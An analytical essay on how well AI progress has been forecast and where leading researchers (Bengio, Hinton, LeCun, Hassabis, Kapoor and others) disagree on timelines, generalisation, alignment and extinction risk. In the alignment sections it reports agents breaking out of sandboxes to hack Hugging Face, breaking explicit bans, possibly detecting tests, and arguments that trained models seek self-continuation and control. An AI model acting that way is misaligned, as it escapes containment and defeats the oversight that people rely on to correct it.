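The largest scored test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

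A strong record in other fields was therefore little help in predicting AI. More recent forecasts have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Made in | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt: eight-hour tasks plausible by August 2025 | 2025 | Just over two hours | Too fast |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: the pace of progress in *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 70–90% of that pace by August 2026 | Too fast |
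| Murphy and colleagues: 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | Happened in 2026 | Probably too slow |
| Cotra: a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours by September | Too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute: an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | April–May 2026 | About seven hours by September | Too slow |

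The two time horizons for September are approximate, since they come from the report that GPT-6 Astra can finish a working week's task.

The Millennium Prize forecast wasn't wrong as stated, because the experts gave success a 60% chance by 2040. But spread evenly over the 15 years of the forecast, that would be only about a 4% chance per year.

Cotra's forecast looked too low within weeks. In January, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40, in case progress had recently sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess may turn out slightly too high, because at METR's latest doubling time, 40 hours in early September would become about 85 by the end of December.

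The panel's error has a similar cause. The record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling time of about seven months, the old long-run rate. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the September estimate is right, AI was already close to that level. On this question, unlike in 2022, the superforecasters' forecast was more accurate than the experts'.

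Some forecasting errors depend on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. He also thought horizons on AI companies' internal work were a half to a third as long as METR's. Naam later found a much larger gap in OpenAI's and Google's data, so the forecaster was probably too optimistic about ordinary tasks.

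Anthropic made a more ambitious forecast when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research turned this into a testable claim and judged it unlikely. In October Anthropic's models still could not handle the most important parts of model training alone, so the prediction will probably turn out to be wrong.

The AI Futures forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's new tasks suggested faster growth. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

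These results justify adjusting short-term forecasts of test scores upwards. They give less reason to adjust forecasts about AGI in 2050, because nobody has yet been able to measure the accuracy of forecasts about AI doing every office job.

### Where the 23 years between 2027 and 2050 come from

The two forecasts concern different milestones at different dates, but the published figures let us roughly divide the gap between them into parts. The sizes of those parts, given below, are estimates.

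| Source of the difference | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Survey date | 1–3 years | How far the AI Futures authors moved between August and November |
| Milestone | 1–3 years | AI Futures' short step from AI research to all white-collar work, plus time for a commercial release and the panel's agreement |
| Beliefs | 17–21 years | The remainder |

Kokotajlo's forecasts give the lower figure for the effect of the survey date. In August he saw a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. Lifland's forecasts shifted more. In August his median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but in November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, at least two years earlier than that. The expert panel might change its forecasts less in response to the same evidence, since its views on AI's impact changed only slightly in nine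 months.

The choice of milestone matters little only if AI Futures is right that automated researchers would soon master everything else. The panel seems to disagree. Its median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but expected AGI 20 years later, and the superforecasters' dates for the two were 19 years apart. Software progress seems to be about three years ahead of the experts' forecast. If they made their AGI forecast earlier by the same amount, their median would still be about 2047.

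So most of the disagreement is about how long AI will take to go from excelling at software and research to doing every other kind of office work. Tadepalli argues that METR's assessment of Anthropic is no evidence on this, because it covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect long delays usually point to outside obstacles, such as how hard it is to collect training data in other fields, and faster AI research might not remove them.

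Removing the forecasts' conditions doesn't close the gap between them either. Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the panel's date moves to the late 2050s. Allowing for a deliberate slowdown also moves AI Futures' date later, by an amount that depends on politics.

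## Where do leading researchers disagree, and why?

Leading researchers mostly agree that AI is improving quickly. They disagree about whether present methods can produce general intelligence, whether success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to messier ones, how fast the effects will reach society, and whether people can keep control of much more capable systems. Experiments could settle much of this within a few years, but not how much danger is acceptable or who may accept it on everyone's behalf.

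| Researcher | Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, LawZero and University of Montreal | 8 October | Companies can't control what they are building, and staff who put safety first should leave |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly at Google | 20 November | There is a "significant chance" that AI exterminates people, but they could still prevent it |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | 1 October | He isn't worried "at all" about extinction |
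| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 3 December | AGI may be only a few years away, though models still lack two important abilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September–November | AI could be catastrophic and companies should slow down, but Anthropic keeps building it |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 9 September | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, but current models are low-risk |
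| Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, STABL | 10 November | AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change |

### Can present methods reach general intelligence?

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In his view, learning to predict the next word works well in programming and mathematics because the sequences are fairly predictable, but most of what happens in the physical world isn't. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car. His company is developing "world models", which are meant to learn physical cause and effect well enough to predict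 what an action will do.

He also argues from the amount of data. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by looking at it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online. Round numbers make the comparison plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in 115 terabytes. Thirty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, come to 120 terabytes. The child has therefore received about as much data as the chatbot, mostly in one home.

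But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is nearly identical to the next, whereas people wrote text after working out what was worth saying. Children who are blind from birth also become intelligent. And today's models learn from more than text. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that pre-training includes images and videos, and that models then learn by trial and error to use software and deal with people. In late November, LeCun claimed in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) that training on written text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. That could be true, and the systems companies are building could still reach that level.

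LeCun expects language models to excel at mathematics, so the year's mathematical proofs don't refute him. A better test would be whether a robot controlled by a descendant of today's language models could learn an unfamiliar household job in an afternoon. If it could, his argument would be much weaker. His opponents would have to reconsider if AMI's world models learned such jobs while much larger language models kept failing.

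Hassabis is closer to the optimists, and his timeline has shortened. He used to say, usually, that AGI was five to ten years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that his estimate went from three to five years in June 2026 to two to three years in October. After accounting for the four months that passed, the near end of his range is eight months earlier, moving from mid-2029 to autumn 2028, and the far end is 20 months earlier, moving from mid-2031 to autumn 2029.

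Hassabis still thinks AI models are missing something. In a conversation at MIT, reported in 虎嗅's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said that they make mistakes on basic problems and can't come up with an original idea on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November, and the Lean community certified the proof, but Hassabis is asking whether an AI could have proposed the hypothesis.

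In February, Hassabis proposed an "Einstein test" for originality, which 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Developers would train an AI only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out Einstein's 1905 papers unaided. Passing would be strong evidence of originality, but failing would be less informative, because people had written far less by 1900 than a modern model needs for training. The AI would also lack Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements of the photoelectric effect, which Einstein used.

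This argument is partly about definitions, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute the meaning of both "intelligence" and "generality". Hassabis's standard is a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical. AI could still do most office work even if LeCun is right about the physical world.

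### Do gains on checkable tasks spread?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues object that most evaluations of self-improvement use tasks whose success is easy to verify.

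AI can improve quickly at open-ended tasks even while the gap between them and checkable tasks grows. Suppose the length of checkable tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, and the length of open-ended tasks every eight. In two years the first grows 64-fold and the second eightfold. The gap has widened by a factor of eight, but people who use AI for open-ended work would still see a dramatic improvement. So the dispute is about the growth rate on open-ended work, which nobody has measured well.

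One reason to expect the gains to spread is that most open-ended jobs contain many checkable parts. Hinton gave an example in an interview on 6 October, summarised in 虎嗅's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He discussed with GPT a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and it designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The same cycle used to take him a week. He still had to choose the question and decide what the results meant. This kind of help starts the feedback loops that Cotra and Davidson describe, even if Naam is right that agents can't yet do much real research alone.

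Hassabis also expects mathematics and other verifiable fields to advance first, and the physical sciences to follow more slowly because they need experiments.

It is hard to decide what to reward a model for when no program can check its answers. Developers can train it on human approval, but Bengio notes that people often rate flattering text above true text. A model trained to please reviewers might learn to write papers that look important. That is a good reason to expect slower progress on open-ended work, though better graders could reduce the problem.

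Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with newer models, which makes their claim unusually easy to check. They would have to revise it if reviewers who didn't know who wrote each paper began accepting agents' papers about as often as those of good human researchers. If agents' papers were still being rejected after several more generations of models, while scores in mathematics and programming kept rising, that would be strong evidence against the other side.

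### Do institutions or capabilities set the pace?

Even an AI that could do every kind of research would face delays outside research. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. If a drug needs five years of research and seven of trials, making the research ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5, and making it instantaneous saves only another six months.

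They don't treat the seven years as fixed, and ask whether better simulation or different regulation could safely shorten trials. They also criticise people who use such obstacles as a reason to stop thinking about change.

This develops an earlier view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The essay put electricity and the internet in the same category, though critics sometimes took "normal" to mean minor. The new text gives much more attention to the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which the three now want to measure.

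On the other side, Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2024 essay by Amodei as predicting that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. Hassabis said in June that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The progress of his own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is a reason for caution, at least about medicine. It began in 2021, has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors, and planned its first human trial for the end of 2026. Hassabis acknowledged at MIT that scarce data and slow trials hold the work back.

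But an AI can cause harm without an organisation adopting it. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without the company first changing how it worked. AI companies can also use their own models for research as soon as the models work, without a regulator approving each use. Slow institutions are therefore a better reason to expect delayed benefits than delayed dangers. Kapoor and colleagues propose making society more resilient, so that it can withstand misuse and accidents even when powerful models are widely available. They call this the most neglected defence.

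A sharp rise in the number of new treatments that pass trials each year would support Hassabis and Amodei's view. If employment and output had barely changed several years after AI became able to do most office tasks, that would support Kapoor and colleagues.

### Will alignment keep up?

Bengio expects AI models to misbehave more severely as they improve, unless developers change how they train them. His argument, published on 11 September, starts with pre-training, where models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals and so reproduce some of those goals. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded actions more likely. A larger model, trained for longer, is better at finding such actions, including ones its developers never considered. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a model may behave as if it wanted them even though nobody asked it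 to.

Hinton illustrates the danger with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In an interview that Ma (2026) recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said a moderately intelligent agent might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. More intelligence could therefore make AI safer if its main concern were human well-being. Hinton thinks that for now its main concern is whatever goal it has been given, and that a much smarter AI would often take control to get things done.

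LeCun rejects this reading of the recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he says in Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, some security specialists take a milder version of this view, arguing that the incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

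LeCun has a point about containment, but he describes the agents too generously. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that agents had acted against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In experiments, Claude Mythos 5 and many of the agents Vaid studied also sometimes broke explicit bans. Ma reports that the safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack didn't prevent further break-ins.

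The two camps are closer on what to do next. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that on 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack. Someone who blames leaky sandboxes could support that too. The camps still disagree about whether good containment will be enough when the AI is much more capable than the people who built the sandbox.

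Bengio is not pessimistic about alignment in general. In October he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that there is a path to AI that is safe by design. He founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build such AI, starting with a system that makes honest predictions instead of pursuing goals. Critics doubt that the approach will work as well in practice as he expects, or that it can catch up with frontier models soon enough to matter.

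LeCun would probably change his mind only if agents escaped from a sandbox that independent security experts had judged sound. Bengio would have to reconsider if newer, more capable models caused fewer serious incidents in real use without a change in the basic training method. AISI's simulated attacks don't resolve the disagreement, because the trend differed between companies and some models may have detected that they were being tested.

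### What does a 10% chance of catastrophe mean?

Constantin reports that Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will drive people extinct within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, objected that the estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction.

Huang is right in the sense that there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate such a probability, and two experts with the same evidence can reach very different numbers. A personal probability describes how strongly someone believes something. Hinton's estimate shows that he considers extinction a real possibility, far more likely than one in a million, but it doesn't show that 10% is more accurate than 5%.

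The period matters as much as the percentage. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade, according to Ali (2026). If the risk were the same every year, a probability P over n years would correspond to a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The table assumes a period of 30 years for Hinton's estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% | 10 years | More than 1.0% |
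| Hinton, lower figure of 10% | 30 years | 0.35% |
| Hinton, upper figure of 20% | 30 years | 0.74% |

Hubinger is the more worried of the two on this measure, although his number looks smaller. But he doesn't think the risk is constant. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that he judges current models to be low-risk, so nearly all of his 10% must come from models that don't exist yet. He also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for solving the problem.

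Estimates of AI risk combine beliefs about the technology with beliefs about how people will respond to it. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 30% without strong safeguards and 5% with them. One thinks there is a 60% chance that governments and companies will adopt safeguards in time, and the other thinks there is a 90% chance. Their overall estimates are 15% and 7.5%, and the difference comes entirely from their views on adoption.

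Waiting for the outcome won't do much to settle disagreements about extinction risk. If one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 15% and another puts it at 0.1%, both expect survival. Survival would therefore favour the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.2, and after extinction nobody would be left to compare the two. Evidence from sandbox tests, research papers and incident rates is more useful because it can change minds before the outcome is known.

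### How much risk is acceptable?

Hinton says that no one would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works well for a passenger who can take the next bus, but delaying AI would also delay the large health benefits that Hinton himself expects.

People who use the same method to decide whether to delay advanced AI can still disagree on the factual question of how much safety a year would add. If, hypothetically, advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would result in six million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.075-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. The delay would therefore save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

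The method involves value judgments. Someone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. Bengio writes that he found it "unbearable" to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance. Others object that the public never agreed to take the risk. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

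Hassabis and Hinton both think there is little time left, but they want different things from governments. In October, Hassabis said that rushing to regulate a technology nobody understands would almost certainly produce bad rules, and that bad rules are worse than none. That month, Hinton called for companies to prove that their models are safe before release, as makers of medicines must, and said there might be only a year or two to prepare. They disagree partly about how competent regulators would be and partly about whether it is riskier to regulate too hastily or too late.

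Hinton's emphasis has shifted this autumn. In September he compared good regulation to a steering wheel rather than brakes. By 20 November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. That month Hinton also said it might have been better never to develop AI, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*.

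The most practical disagreement is about whether people worried about frontier AI should help build it. Anthropic argues that if it stopped, China might build it first. Hinton isn't convinced, and Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, rejects the argument because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. The answer depends on the effect of leaving, which could increase the danger if less careful people replace those who leave, or reduce it if enough people leave to slow the companies or force governments to act. Hubinger and Coxon, for example, were both alarmed about extinction, but only Coxon left.

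### Who has a stake in the answer?

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain from being believed. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Warnings about AI's power might attract investors by making the technology sound important, though LeCun calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Either way, Amodei has strong financial reasons to believe that a responsible company should keep building AI. Huang's company sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown.

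The critics have interests too. LeCun reportedly raised $1 billion for a company that will be worth far more if language models turn out to be a dead end. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and Bengio hopes to raise billions more. In his letter urging researchers to leave the frontier companies, he also writes that LawZero and similar groups need "people like you". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced their position while launching STABL, a research organisation built around it. The Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter covered Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's share sale, also led a public statement against Anthropic the day before the sale.

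Hinton, who left Google three years ago, has a less obvious financial interest, but he has a reputation to defend. So do researchers on every side who have spent years arguing their position in public.

People who resign usually give up a well-paid job, which is good evidence that they mean what they say but weaker evidence that they are right. The most alarmed employees are the most likely to leave, and those who stay may have grown used to the danger. Coxon described "almost resignation" at the companies, where people accept the race and try to do their own part safely.

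Leaving an AI company doesn't end a researcher's connections either. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he would soon join METR, which assesses his former employer. His experience should help METR ask better questions, but he already holds a firm public view that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety.

LeCun says many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with AI's risks to humanity. Even if he is right about their motives, that isn't evidence against Bengio's account of reinforcement learning. Similarly, companies accused of only protecting their profits may still be right.

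Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Hubinger said publicly that his own employer had no plan for the central problem. Hassabis, who runs a drug company, said that AI can't remove the delays in testing drugs. Bengio admits that for years, until ChatGPT made it impossible, he played down the danger through "motivated reasoning" because he wanted to continue the work he loved.
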